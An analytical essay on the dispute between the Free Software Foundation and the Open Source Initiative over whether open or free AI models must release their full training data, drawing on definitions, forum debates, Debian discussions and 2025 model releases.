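# The Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative on Whether Open AI Requires Open Training Data

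## Free software, open source and the parts of an AI model

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) are the nonprofit organisations that maintain the standard definitions of free software and open source software. For about 25 years the two definitions covered almost the same programs, but in October 2024 the organisations disagreed over artificial intelligence. The FSF said that it could not call an AI system free unless all of its training data was free too. Six days later the OSI published a definition of open source AI that requires developers to describe their model's training data but not to release all of it. Both organisations started from rules that their founders wrote for programs, which people write as text. A model gets most of its behaviour from data, and the older rules leave it unclear what its developer must share.

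### Two definitions of nearly the same software

Richard Stallman founded the FSF in 1985 to support the GNU Project, an effort to build an operating system that its users could copy and change. *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, by FSF staff members Kooyman and Siewicz, dates the Free Software Definition to February 1986. The FSF also wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone change and pass on a program as long as they pass on the same rights with it.

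In the current wording, the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free if its users have four freedoms:

- to run the program as they wish, for any purpose (freedom 0);
- to study how it works and change it (freedom 1);
- to redistribute copies (freedom 2);
- to distribute their modified versions (freedom 3).

The freedoms are numbered from zero because one was added late. Around 1990 the list had three items. When Stallman's group saw that it had left out the freedom to run the program, it put that one ahead of the others as the most basic. A free program may cost money, and businesses must be able to use and sell it.

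The OSI is younger and grew out of a disagreement about how to argue for this kind of software. The Open Source Initiative (2006) traces its origin to a meeting in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, shortly after the browser company Netscape announced the release of its source code. The people there thought that Netscape's business reasons would persuade other companies, and they wanted a label without the political associations of "free software". Christine Peterson suggested "open source". Later that month Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the OSI. Perens had already drafted the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a free operating system, uses to decide which software to include. The OSI removed the references to Debian and called the result the Open Source Definition (OSD).

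By Stallman's account, the OSD therefore descends indirectly from the FSF's criteria and is only a little looser. His *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* gives a few examples of programs that are open source but not free. The OSI accepts the licence of Open Watcom, a compiler, but the FSF does not, because it forbids people to modify the program and use their version privately. Such cases are rare, and Stallman's main objection concerns values. In the launch announcement of November 1998, reproduced in the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Launch* (2007), Raymond described the campaign as an argument for free software on grounds of "reliability, cost, and strategic business risk". The FSF holds that a program its users cannot control wrongs them, however reliable it is. Stallman imagines an open source enthusiast and a free software activist who each encounter a proprietary program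 that works very well. The enthusiast is surprised and asks for a copy, while the activist turns it down and supports a project to write a free replacement.

The difference between these two philosophies affects how willing each side is to accept the drawbacks of a strict rule. If requiring all the training data left few useful open models, someone who values openness for its results would have a reason to reconsider the requirement, but someone who believes users are entitled to the four freedoms would not. The two positions on AI cannot be inferred from these philosophies alone, however, because both organisations argue about AI from the freedoms to study and to modify.

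### Source code and the preferred form

Programmers write source code in languages such as C, using names and comments that other programmers can follow. A compiler then translates it into the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. Suppose a program locks an account after three wrong passwords. In the source code, the number three appears next to a name like "max_attempts", and a programmer can change it to five in a few seconds. The compiled file usually contains the same three among millions of other numbers, without the name or comments. Permission to change the program is of little use to someone who has only that file. The GNU Project therefore makes access to source code a precondition of freedoms 1 and 3, though running and copying a program do not require it.

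A rule requiring developers to supply source code must define source, or a developer could comply by handing over code with every name scrambled. Point 2 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) requires source code to be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". It also rules out deliberately obfuscated code and intermediate forms such as the output of a translator. The GNU Project likewise defines source as the preferred form for making changes, and adds that the form developers actually edit counts as the source for their own versions.

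With ordinary programs, this test secures two things. It puts newcomers on an equal footing with the original developer, because both work on the same files. It also lets them see how the program works, because somebody wrote in those files what it should do. Since the same test secured both, nobody had much reason to ask which mattered more.

### Code and data in Quake III Arena

Software has long come with data, and developers have sometimes released one under a free licence without the other. id Software published the shooting game Quake III Arena in 1999 and released its source code under the GPL in August 2005. The readme file, *Quake III Arena GPL source release*, lists the game code, the graphics code, a map editor and a compiler that turns edited maps into playable ones. The game's own maps and textures stayed under id Software's licence. The volunteer project ioquake3, which maintains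 the released code, still requires visitors to its *Patch Data* page to accept that licence before they can download updated data files. Debian users have to find the main 480-megabyte data file themselves, and *Installing Quake III Arena data* directs them to get it from a CD-ROM or an existing installation.

Developers could build on the code without id Software's maps, because the engine loads any map in the right format and behaves the same whichever one it loads. Within days of the release, volunteers started OpenArena, a free game in the same style. Another group had been working since 2000 on Tremulous, a humans-against-aliens modification of the commercial game, and now turned it into a standalone game with code under the GPL and artwork under a Creative Commons licence.

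id Software's release of the Quake III engine as free software, without the game data, is a partial precedent for releasing an AI model without its training data. It shows that free code can be very useful even when the data that accompanies it is not free. But the data serves nearly opposite purposes in the two cases. People need id Software's data to play the original Quake III, but not to study or change the engine. An AI model runs without its training data, but someone would want that data to find out why the model behaves as it does or to remake it differently.

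### What goes into a trained model

To train a model, a developer starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, often at random values. A program runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The finished weights determine what the model does. The following table lists the main parts in the order a developer needs them, drawing on the component guide in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) and the slides by Kooyman and Siewicz.

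| Part | What it is | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The texts, images or messages that the developer collects | Inspecting what the model learned from; selecting differently and training again |
| Data-processing code | Programs that gather the data, remove invalid items, sometimes generate artificial examples, and convert everything into the form that training needs | Repeating the preparation; putting new data into the same form |
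| Training code | Programs that define the model's structure and adjust its weights | Training a model of the same design from scratch |
| Training settings | Starting values, the size of each adjustment, the number of examples per step and similar choices | Repeating the training run closely |
| Weights | The numbers that result from training | Running the model; training it further on new examples |
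| Code to run the model | Programs that pass an input through the weights and return the output | Using the model |

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases by how complete they are, divides them more finely, into 16 components, including the code and data for evaluating the model. It sorts these into code, data and documentation, puts the weights under data and recommends a data licence for them. On that classification, a licence written for source code does not obviously fit the weights, which largely determine the model's output.

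Developers can and do release these parts separately. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, even if the developer releases nothing else. Critics use the term "open-washing" when a developer calls a release "open" but withholds parts or rights that the word implies. That criticism depends on some agreement about what the word implies.

Training an AI model is like compiling a program, with the training code as the compiler, the training data as the source code and the weights as the compiled program. The analogy holds for how the weights are produced but not for how they are modified afterwards. Developers routinely change finished weights by training them further, whereas programmers seldom edit a compiled program if they have any choice.

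### A spam filter trained on private email

A small model shows the difficulty better than a large one. The mail server Stalwart includes a spam filter of a simple and common kind. It breaks each message into features, such as the words in it and the domains it links to, and holds one learned weight for each feature. The probability that a message is spam is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

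In the simplest version, $x_i$ is 1 if the message has feature $i$ and 0 if it does not, $w_i$ is the weight of that feature, and $b$ is a constant. In an invented example, $b$ is −0.5, the word "prize" has a weight of 2.1 and the word "meeting" has a weight of −1.7. A message with "prize" and no other known feature gets a sum of 1.6, which gives an 83 per cent probability that it is spam. If the message also contains "meeting", the sum falls to −0.1 and the probability to about 48 per cent.

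Suppose the owner trained this filter on ten years of private email and now wants to publish it as free software. The training code is source code in the ordinary sense, since somebody wrote it and anyone can edit it. But the same code would produce a different filter from another person's mail, so the owner can't share this filter by publishing the code alone. What the filter learned is in the weights, and in so simple a model people can even read them. A reader can see that "meeting" counts as evidence against spam and by how much, but not whether this came from thousands of messages or a dozen, or whether the owner had misfiled some of them. A reader could find that out from the email, but it is full of other people's messages, and people don't correct a spam filter by rewriting old mail.

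Debian's developers argued over almost exactly this case in May 2025. Sam Hartman described a working filter in a message to one of the project's mailing lists, *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025). Hartman uses rspamd, a program with two learning classifiers, and improves it by training it on more messages, each of which changes the existing weights. Hartman never goes back to the original mail and has not kept all of it. Hartman argued that if the preferred form is whatever the developer actually works on, then the weights are the preferred form here. That argument is strong if judged by the GNU Project's sentence about the form a developer changes.

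Allbery (2025), in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, replied that such a filter database is useful and not immoral to have, but is not free software. Allbery explained why at length in another thread, *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025). Weights are enough for some of the changes people want to make, but not all. People also cannot analyse the weights to learn how the developer built the model or what choices went into labelling the examples, and Allbery thinks source code should reveal such things as well as being convenient to edit.

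The invented filter illustrates the first point. Its owner can lower the weight of "prize" by hand or by training on new messages. But if the original features did not include the hour a message arrived, the weights contain no information about it. To make the filter use the hour, the owner has to train a new version on the old mail or wait for new mail. Hartman's method would eventually produce that version, but without the ten years of evidence.

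A participant named Ansgar pointed out that neither spam nor a letter from a friend comes with a free licence, so a duty to publish the training mail would rule out even mundane classifiers. Hartman agreed in a later message and described an awkward consequence. If the developer has deleted the mail, the weights might pass as free because nobody has a better form to work on, but if the developer has kept it, Debian would have to ask whether the developer holds a more preferred form than everyone else does. Two identical filters could therefore get different verdicts depending on whether the developer kept the mail. Allbery avoids this inconsistency by asking for the training data even where the developer never retained it, but under that rule a filter trained on ordinary private mail can hardly ever be free software.

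So a C program's source code both puts users on an equal footing with the developer and shows them how the program was made, but with a spam filter they can have one without the other. Debian had not settled the question, although the Open Source Definition is derived from its guidelines. In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), under which a model without its original training data or program would fail the guidelines, but later withdrew it. A rival text, *Proposal Alternative* (2025), would have required a preferred form for modifying the model and accepted that this might be either the training data or a base model, meaning a general model that others can train further.

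Neither organisation found an obvious equivalent of source code for a whole AI model. The OSI recalls in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that when it began work on AI, "nobody had a clear answer" to what the preferred form for modifying an AI system is. Kooyman and Siewicz told an audience in February 2025 that the parts of machine learning that are not software have no equivalent of source code. If no single part of a model is its source code, it is unclear what a developer must release so that other people can study and change the model.

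## The OSI's definition and its case for describing training data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) counts data information, code and parameters together as the source code of a model. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), released on 28 October 2024, takes its freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system from the Free Software Definition. To exercise these freedoms, users must have the preferred form for modifying the system, which for machine learning consists of those three elements. The same requirement applies to a developer who offers only a model or a set of weights, so weights released without the data information and code do not qualify as "open source weights".

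### What a developer must supply

Data information is a description of the training data, detailed enough "that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must include:

- a complete description of all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, covering where it came from, its scope and characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it;
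- a list of all the publicly available training data and where to find it;
- a list of all the training data that people can obtain from third parties and where to get it, even if they have to pay.

The developer must publish the description of the training data under terms that the OSI approves, but the data itself may be under any terms or stay private.

The rule on code is stricter. Developers must release the complete source code used to train and run the system, under an OSI-approved licence, and the code must fully specify how they processed the data and carried out the training. This includes the settings of the training run and supporting programs such as the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. The older Open Source Definition doesn't require developers to release their tools, and people can write open source software with a proprietary compiler. The OSI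 explains in its list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) that compilers follow formal or customary standards, so a programmer can replace one with another. Training code follows no such standard, and without it other people could not build their own version of the system.

The parameters are the weights and any other configuration settings. The OSI suggests but does not require including checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It refers to "terms" for parameters and "licenses" for code because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. If it does not, there may be nothing to license, but the developer must still state explicitly that the parameters are freely available to everyone. For any of the three elements, the developer may also require people to release modified versions under the same terms, as the GPL does for programs.

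### Whether the data itself must be shared

The FAQ divides training data into four classes by what the law allows people to do with it. The FAQ and the definition differ slightly in what they require of developers for each class.

| Class | What it covers | Owed according to the FAQ | Owed under the definition's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, preserve, modify and reshare | The data | A description, and a listing if the data is publicly available |
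| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as it stays online | Full details of where to obtain it | A description and a listing |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, possibly for a fee | Full details of where to obtain it | A description and a listing |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot share for reasons it can explain, such as personal information | A detailed description | A description |

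The FAQ says that open data "must be shared", and elsewhere it includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form. The definition contains neither phrase. Suppose a company pays people to write 50,000 questions and answers, owns all the rights to them, trains a model on them and never publishes them. The company could legally share this data, so the FAQ requires it to. But the data is neither publicly available nor obtainable from a third party, so the definition's text requires only a thorough description.

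The OSI knew about the problem before it released version 1.0. In *The OSAID requires training data to be shared*, a post on the OSI's forum, Nick announced on its behalf that developers with the right to share their training data "must do so". A member named Mark pointed out that people usually treat a FAQ as informative, not binding, and asked whether the main text would change too. Nick replied that it was "receiving similar changes". The OSI then presented the first release candidate in *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, where it admitted that it had "failed to make clear the basic requirement" to share data where possible and promised to look for better wording in the second candidate. But no sentence in version 1.0 creates this requirement, and Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* (2024) found no material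 difference between the final text and the first candidate.

The definition's text is binding because the OSI's board approved it, while the FAQ only explains it. *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), a legal commentary on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, concluded that the definition does not require developers to provide training data. In its checklist for reviewers, the OSI also assumes that some developers will withhold their datasets. In that case, the OSI tells reviewers to use other documents, such as a research paper or a data card (a short summary of a dataset), to judge whether the developer has supplied enough information.

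The OSI's later statements conflict on whether the OSAID requires developers to share training data whenever they can. In *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), the OSI summarised its rule as the complete training data, or detailed information "when distribution isn't possible". In May 2026, the G7's digital ministers approved a shared vocabulary for open AI, which the OSI had helped to draft. It allows the developer of an open source AI system to withhold training data only where sharing it is "legally or technically impossible" (G7, 2026). The Open Source Initiative (2026) listed this restriction among the differences between the G7's criteria and the OSAID, which implies that the OSAID does not already oblige developers to share whatever they can.

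### How the OSI arrived at the rule

The OSI wrote the definition under time pressure. By its own account, it proposed a consultation in early 2023 that would end in 2025. Its partners feared that by then "open source AI" would have lost any clear meaning, or that European regulators would have defined the term. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required the definition to come with real examples, which made it difficult to adopt a standard that hardly any existing system could meet.

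In February 2024 four groups of volunteers examined the language models BLOOM, Pythia and Llama 2 and the computer vision library OpenCV, one system per group. They voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share the system. Training code, model architecture and parameters came out as "required", data-processing code as "likely required", and training datasets only as "maybe required". The OSI says that it drew the line between "likely" and "maybe" arbitrarily, to test whether it could exclude models such as Llama 2 without requiring datasets. Critics thought Llama 2 would clearly never pass as open source. The OSI also wanted to keep Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States. In the trial reviews that followed, Pythia passed and Llama 2 did not.

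Critics said the selection of volunteers was biased and voting was the wrong method. They also noticed that only the Llama 2 group, which included two employees of Meta, the model's maker, had been able to cast negative votes. The OSI removed those votes, counted again and got the same result.

Until shortly before the release, the drafts required less than version 1.0 does. Under the checklist for version 0.0.9, a developer could meet the data requirement with just one of these: the datasets, a research paper, a technical report or a data card. Forum members objected that a data card alone could be enough. The release candidate replaced these options with the complete description and the two lists. On 10 and 11 October 2024, the OSI brought 18 experts from 15 countries to Paris to discuss how people should design, license and regulate training datasets. A white paper from Open Future (2025)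 included their recommendations, but it came out after the definition and did not alter it.

### The argument and its premises

The OSI's case for accepting a description has four premises:

1. Training data is not source code. People write programs, whereas a model acquires its abilities during training, often in ways that its developers cannot predict or explain.
2. Practitioners can modify a trained model without the training data, although they need the data to study it.
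3. Laws that allow developers to train on data often forbid them to pass it on.
4. A rule requiring all the data would therefore confine open source AI to models trained on open data, which the OSI expects to be a tiny niche.

The first premise is true but settles little, because the preferred form is what someone would work on to change the system, whoever or whatever produced it. The OSI includes a model's weights even though nobody writes those by hand either.

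The third has the best support. European copyright law lets developers mine texts for training but does not let them redistribute those texts. Patients may agree to the use of their records in a medical model without agreeing to publication. The law also varies between countries, so a picture that is free to share in one may not be in another. The OSI's 2025 report mentions Italy's state copyright on Michelangelo's David as an example. Almost any very large dataset also contains some copyrighted material by accident. If every item had to be shareable, a model could lose its open source status years after its release because someone found one item that was not.

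An article from All Things Open, the conference where the OSI launched the definition, goes further and warns that requiring developers to publish datasets could force them to break copyright law. This overstates the risk, because a developer who cannot publish the data can still release the model without calling it open source.

These legal obstacles justify an exception for data that developers cannot share, but they do not justify letting the company keep its own 50,000 questions and answers private. The argument therefore supports the rule in the FAQ, and the G7's version of it, better than it supports the text the OSI adopted.

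Someone could also accept everything the OSI says about the law and still conclude that a model trained on private medical records is useful but not open source. To answer this, the OSI needs its fourth premise, which is about consequences. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, it points out that the GNU Project has long accepted compromises, such as exceptions for system libraries, in exchange for more free tools. It also argues that replacing unshareable data with synthetic (artificial) data is expensive and untested at scale. How strong the consequences are depends on how many capable models come with all their data. Some do, including the OLMo models from the research institute AI2.

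### Modifying a model without its data

The second premise matters most for the definition, because the OSI uses it to leave the data out of the preferred form. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, said at the Open Source Summit Europe that data is essential for understanding a system but is not the preferred form for changing it. A post on the OSI's forum, *OSAID RC1 still mentions the freedom to study*, quoted him and concluded that because the definition accepts models whose data outsiders cannot see, it does not fully secure the freedom to study, which it promises alongside the freedom to modify.

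The critic julia ferraioli objected to both parts of the OSI's position. She argued that without the training data, people can fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) but cannot fully study or modify it.

The OSI is right about fine-tuning. Someone who wants a general language model to answer questions about tax law needs the weights, some code and tax law examples. The original training data would add little. Sam Hartman maintained a spam filter in the same way.

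Other changes start from the training data rather than the weights. Suppose users discover that a model learned false medical advice from one website. With the original data, a developer can delete that site's pages and train a new model without them. With the weights alone, the developer has to train the existing model to stop giving the advice. Testers can check whether it still gives the advice in reply to the questions they thought of, but even if it doesn't, the weights might still hold the advice and produce it in reply to another question. Neither the FAQ nor the OSI's account of its process reports any experiment on how completely further training removes what a model has learned. The OSI's evidence for the second premise is the volunteers' vote, which produced one ranking for all four freedoms, so it can't show that people need the data for study and not for modification. The verdict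 of "maybe required" is also tentative, which makes it weak support for the distinction.

The OSI's other requirements also fit poorly with the idea that people modify models mainly through the weights. Anyone who only wanted to fine-tune would have little use for the complete code that filtered the original data. The OSI requires this code because it wants people to be able to fork a system, which means taking it over and developing their own version. It gives retraining as an example. Someone could drop the nonpublic data and train a new model on the rest.

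That example is also central to the OSI's reply to critics. The OSI argues that the code and the data information let others fork a system "using the same information as the original developers". They can train on the public part of the data, or follow the description and substitute their own private data. Anyone who wants a stricter standard can add requirements, just as some projects require that a program's compiled form be exactly reproducible, although the Open Source Definition does not.

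The reply works well for a model trained mostly on public data that is still online. It works less well as that data disappears, a risk the OSI acknowledges in the FAQ. For unshareable data, the claim that others get the same information is wrong, because the original developers have the records and everyone else has only a description of them. The developers can correct one wrong label without changing anything else. Outsiders have to assemble a different dataset, so they cannot tell whether a change in the model came from the correction or from the new data.

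### What a skilled person could rebuild

Whether a description is adequate therefore depends on the system that a skilled person can build from it. The OSI takes the term "skilled person" from legal usage, where it means someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for a task. The OSI does not define "substantially equivalent". The phrase cannot mean identical weights, since the OSI observes that even a system's creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably. It could mean similar scores on standard tests, similar answers to most questions, or similar mistakes, and a rebuilt model might meet one of these criteria but not another.

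The OSI gives the example of a hospital that reads the description of another hospital's private dataset and creates one "with identical structure" from its own patients. In a hypothetical case, the first hospital trains a model to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. It examines its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image, and the model learns to treat the mark as a sign of pneumonia without anyone noticing. The second hospital follows the description exactly, but its machines leave no mark. Its model may be just as accurate and even safer, so the description has let others build something similar, as intended. But it has not helped anyone find the flaw in the first model, because the first hospital could not describe a mark it had not noticed, while someone with the images might have seen it.

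In 2024 volunteers tried to assess 13 AI systems for the OSI, using documents the developers had published. Most could not find the documentation they needed to finish, so these trial reviews did not test the standard. The OSI took this difficulty as a reason to keep approving licences and other legal terms, as it does for software, and to leave the assessment of individual AI systems to others. No official body therefore decides whether a particular description of training data is detailed enough.

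### After version 1.0

The OSI had planned for revisions from the start. Its AI committee was to suggest changes to the definition every quarter, and the OSI promised new versions "as necessary" in the slides for its *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025). When Maffulli and the policy analyst Jordan Maris reviewed the first ten months in Amsterdam, they defended the definition as it stood. Maffulli denied that openness is a spectrum and compared open source to a gate that a system either passes or does not. They turned next to data governance, the standards and legal arrangements under which people can share data, and announced an online conference about it for October 2025. They also asked to hear about experience in fields such as biotechnology and medicine, since the discussion had centred on models that generate text and images.

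That same autumn, the abstract of *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a session at All Things Open, mentioned recommendations to the OSI's board for steps "toward an updated version". The G7 text of May 2026 moved away from Maffulli's gate and described openness as a spectrum. It places "Open Source AI with Open Data", which requires the full training data, above "Open Source AI". Duane O'Brien, by then the OSI's executive director, welcomed the document.

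In October 2026 the OSI began a series of meetings on the definition's future, which it calls *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). The first took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October, after the All Things Open conference, and the OSI scheduled another for Barcelona six days later. Both were to follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. According to the Raleigh invitation, a small group of experts would spend the day discussing the definition's impact and practical application. In mid-November 2026, two years after its release, version 1.0 of the definition was still current.

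## The FSF's case for releasing all training data

On 22 October 2024, the Free Software Foundation (FSF) took the position that a machine learning application is free only if users have the four freedoms over its training data as well as its software. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes the central sentence, which extends the four freedoms to "all its training data and the related scripts for processing it". The scripts matter because a developer could publish ten million web pages without releasing the program that discarded half of them before training. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) also requires that code, so the two organizations disagree mainly about the data.

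The FSF presented these as the first conclusions of a working group and called the statement preliminary in its newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024). The statement concedes that some developers have good moral reasons to withhold their data and that using their models could be "ethically excusable", though the FSF would still call those models nonfree.

### Why control requires the data

The Free Software Foundation (2025) explained its reasoning in February 2025 at FOSDEM, an annual free software conference in Brussels. Its speakers, Zoë Kooyman and Krzysztof Siewicz, started from the idea that people should control their own computing. When people use a trained model for a task, they control their computing only if they can study and change the model. Developers often let users change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, but the speakers believed that this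 cannot remove a bias the model has already learned. They concluded that users must also be able to retrain the model from scratch, which requires the training data.

The FSF had little evidence for its claim about bias, and later in the same talk the speakers listed it among their open questions. The day before, at the FOSDEM panel *When is an AI system free/open?* (2025), Aeva Black had offered some support, saying that research shows further training is not enough to remove back doors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger, so developers have to go back to an earlier copy of the weights and start again without the bad data. Ciarán O'Riordan, who works on free software policy, thought publishing the data looked like a dead end and had hoped that people could simply modify the finished model instead, but could not tell whether this gave them enough control.

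The FSF's case also rests on the freedom to study. Even if further training could correct any fault in a model, someone would first have to find the fault, and the training data is often a good place to look.

Both speakers wanted a binary standard, under which an application is either free or nonfree. They worried that accepting "almost free" systems would gradually weaken the meaning of "free". Kooyman also told the panel that the criteria should apply to all systems. Large language models get most of the attention, and their data is especially hard to publish. If the FSF relaxed its rule for these models, it would also excuse the developers of small models who could easily publish their training data.

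One of the FSF's open questions fits poorly with this binary of free and nonfree. Before a free version of Java existed, people could release a Java program under a free licence, but nobody could run it without nonfree software. The FSF called such programs free but trapped. The speakers wondered whether a machine learning application might be trapped in the same way if the law prevented its developer from releasing the data. But the Java programs were complete, and programmers could free them all by writing a free version of Java. A model with secret data is nonfree by the FSF's own rule, and outsiders cannot free it in the same way because the missing part is specific to that model.

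When an audience member asked about the OSI's definition, the FSF's speaker replied, "we are not supportive of their conclusion". The speaker respected the OSI's work but said the FSF was moving towards criteria that fully include training data. The FSF had no deadline but did not expect to take years.

Twenty-two months later, the FSF had still not announced final criteria. In May 2026, the *Machine Learning Team* page of the Free Software Directory, the FSF's catalogue of free programs, described the work as continuing. In the meantime, the directory's editors judged only the software part of machine learning applications. According to Jesień Linuksowa's *Jesienne modelobranie* (2026), a notice for a conference in Kraków that October, Siewicz would teach visitors to tell free language models from open ones and to look for datasets. The 1 December issue of the FSF's newsletter, *Free Software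 Supporter* (2026), announced no criteria either.

### The claim that the two positions are close

In the OSI forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a member welcomed the FSF's statement as a break with the OSI. The member argued that for many nonfree models, most of the work goes into collecting and curating a dataset, so people who cannot see the dataset cannot collaborate on equal terms. The only reply, dated 24 October 2024 in the OSI's forum index, came from someone who speaks for the OSI as "we". They called the member's reading hasty and said the FSF's and OSI's positions were very similar.

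The reply gave two reasons: both organisations deny that training data is a model's source code in the usual sense, and the FSF had admitted a grey area by calling the use of some nonfree models excusable. The writer concluded that the FSF was not saying unequivocally that developers must release training data with the four freedoms.

The FSF denies that training data is source code, which separates it from some of the OSI's other critics. FOSS Force quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier and Bruce Perens, who drafted the original Open Source Definition, as saying that the training data is the source code. The FSF argues instead that users need the data to control what the model does, whatever anyone calls it. The OSI also denies that the data is source code, but it concludes that a description of the data can be enough.

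The second point confuses two questions. The FSF's concession is about when someone may use a nonfree model, but its sentence about training data is about which models are free. Someone can excuse a doctor for using a nonfree diagnostic program without calling the program free.

The FSF's later statements also count against the reply. Its November 2024 newsletter included an item in which Bradley Kuhn said that the OSI's definition fails to give users freedom. Kooyman and Siewicz listed "Training data should be free" under the heading "What we know" in their February 2025 slides, and in 2026 the FSF twice asked for complete training inputs. The reply was right that the FSF had not finished its work, but nothing the FSF has published since has brought it closer to the OSI's position.

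### Available data and freely licensed data

People who ask for open training data may want it to be available, so that anyone can obtain it, or freely licensed, so that anyone can also copy, change and share it. On a social network, tante asked whether a system would count as open source if all its training data were accessible online but some of it, such as videos, came with all rights reserved. The first person to answer said no.

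Access to training data and permission to share it protect different freedoms. With access, people can inspect the data and, where the law allows, train on it. But someone who corrects mislabelled items and wants to publish the improved dataset also needs permission from whoever owns the items. The FSF's 2024 statement asks for both access and permission, since the four freedoms include sharing copies and modified versions.

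Its two demands in 2026 were less clear about this. The first followed *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over books that the AI company Anthropic had downloaded from pirate archives to train its language models. According to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*, the court ruled that training on the books was fair use but left the question of the downloads for trial. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. The FSF received notice of the settlement because it holds a copyright in one of the books, *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Richard Stallman. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* reported that in March 2026 the FSF urged Anthropic and other developers to give their users the models "in freedom".

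The second came in April, in a post against "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid people to use a model for listed purposes such as surveillance or crime prediction. The FSF rejects all such restrictions because they conflict with the freedom to run a program for any purpose. At FOSDEM, its speakers had similarly said that limits meant to prevent environmental harm, even ones they personally favoured, would make an application nonfree. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the FSF's further complaint that these licences do not oblige developers to give users what they need to control their computing.

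The two lists of what users need are almost identical:

| March 2026, to Anthropic and other developers | April 2026, on "Responsible AI" licences |
|---|---|
| Complete training inputs | Complete training inputs |
| The complete model | The trained model |
| Training configuration settings | Training configuration settings |
| The accompanying source code | The source code for training, testing and running |

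The word "complete" rules out the OSI's compromise, which accepts a description in place of missing data. But neither list includes a licence for the data. Anthropic could not have granted one, since it can't give users the freedom to copy and change books that other people own. Publishing the books might also infringe their authors' copyright. So even if Anthropic had handed over everything on the FSF's list, its models would not have met the FSF's October 2024 standard.

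The FSF also had little legal leverage. The biography is under the GNU Free Documentation License, which requires anyone who publishes a modified version to release it under the same terms. But fair use does not depend on a licence, so Anthropic did not need the FSF's permission to train on the book. The FSF had not joined the lawsuit, and said only that it would ask for user freedom as compensation if it ever took part in such a case.

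The speakers at FOSDEM said they opposed using copyright to block the flow of information. Yet if all the data must be free, copyright determines which models can qualify. Requiring only that the data be available has a different weakness, because available data can disappear.

For example, the research group EleutherAI trained Pythia, one of the models in the OSI's trials, on the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources that the group had published for anyone to download. One of the sources, Books3, held nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. In August 2023, a few months after Pythia's release, the site hosting Books3 took it down after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. The removal didn't change Pythia's weights, but anyone who retrained it without those books would get a different model.

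If openness required only that training data be available, Pythia would have qualified at its release and stopped qualifying a few months later, when the books in its data were removed. It never qualified under the FSF's rule, because the books were never under a free licence. It can still meet the OSI's definition, which accepts a thorough description of data that is no longer available. A free licence would have given the books' owners no grounds to demand their removal, although a host can still stop storing free data for other reasons.

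### Whether capable models could comply

The most common objection to the FSF's standard is that almost no useful model could meet it. A participant in another thread on the OSI's forum, *Training data access*, guessed that requiring openly licensed data would exclude 99 per cent of existing models. The participant also thought that letting developers hide their data would be "a historical mistake", and proposed a compromise in which people could access the data even if it wasn't freely licensed.

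Models released in 2025 show how much depends on which of the two demands a developer has to meet:

| Model | Training data | Can others get the data? | Is all of it freely licensed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1, 7 billion parameters | The Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text | Yes | Yes, as far as its compilers could establish |
| Apertus, up to 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | Largely, using public sources and the developers' scripts | No |
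| Olmo 3, up to 32 billion parameters | About 6 trillion tokens | Yes | No |

Comma comes closest to the FSF's standard. Its developers trained it only on works in the public domain or under open licences, and found that it performed about as well as the Llama 2 model of the same size, which Meta had released two years earlier. The comparison is fair in that both models were trained on about two trillion tokens. But by 2025 companies were training small models on many times that amount, and freely licensed text is much scarcer than text in general.

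Swiss public universities and their national supercomputing centre developed Apertus. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of data collection by AI companies, even if the owners did so only after the text was collected. However, honouring these opt-outs did not give the developers a licence to use the remaining text, and most web pages don't carry one. On its developers' general language tests, Apertus scored about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size.

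AI2's Olmo 3 did best against its contemporaries. Its largest reasoning version scored 96 per cent on competition mathematics problems, against 95 for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size. On difficult science questions, Olmo scored 58 per cent and Qwen 67. AI2 published the dataset under an open licence, but that licence covers the collection and does not remove copyright in the web pages it contains.

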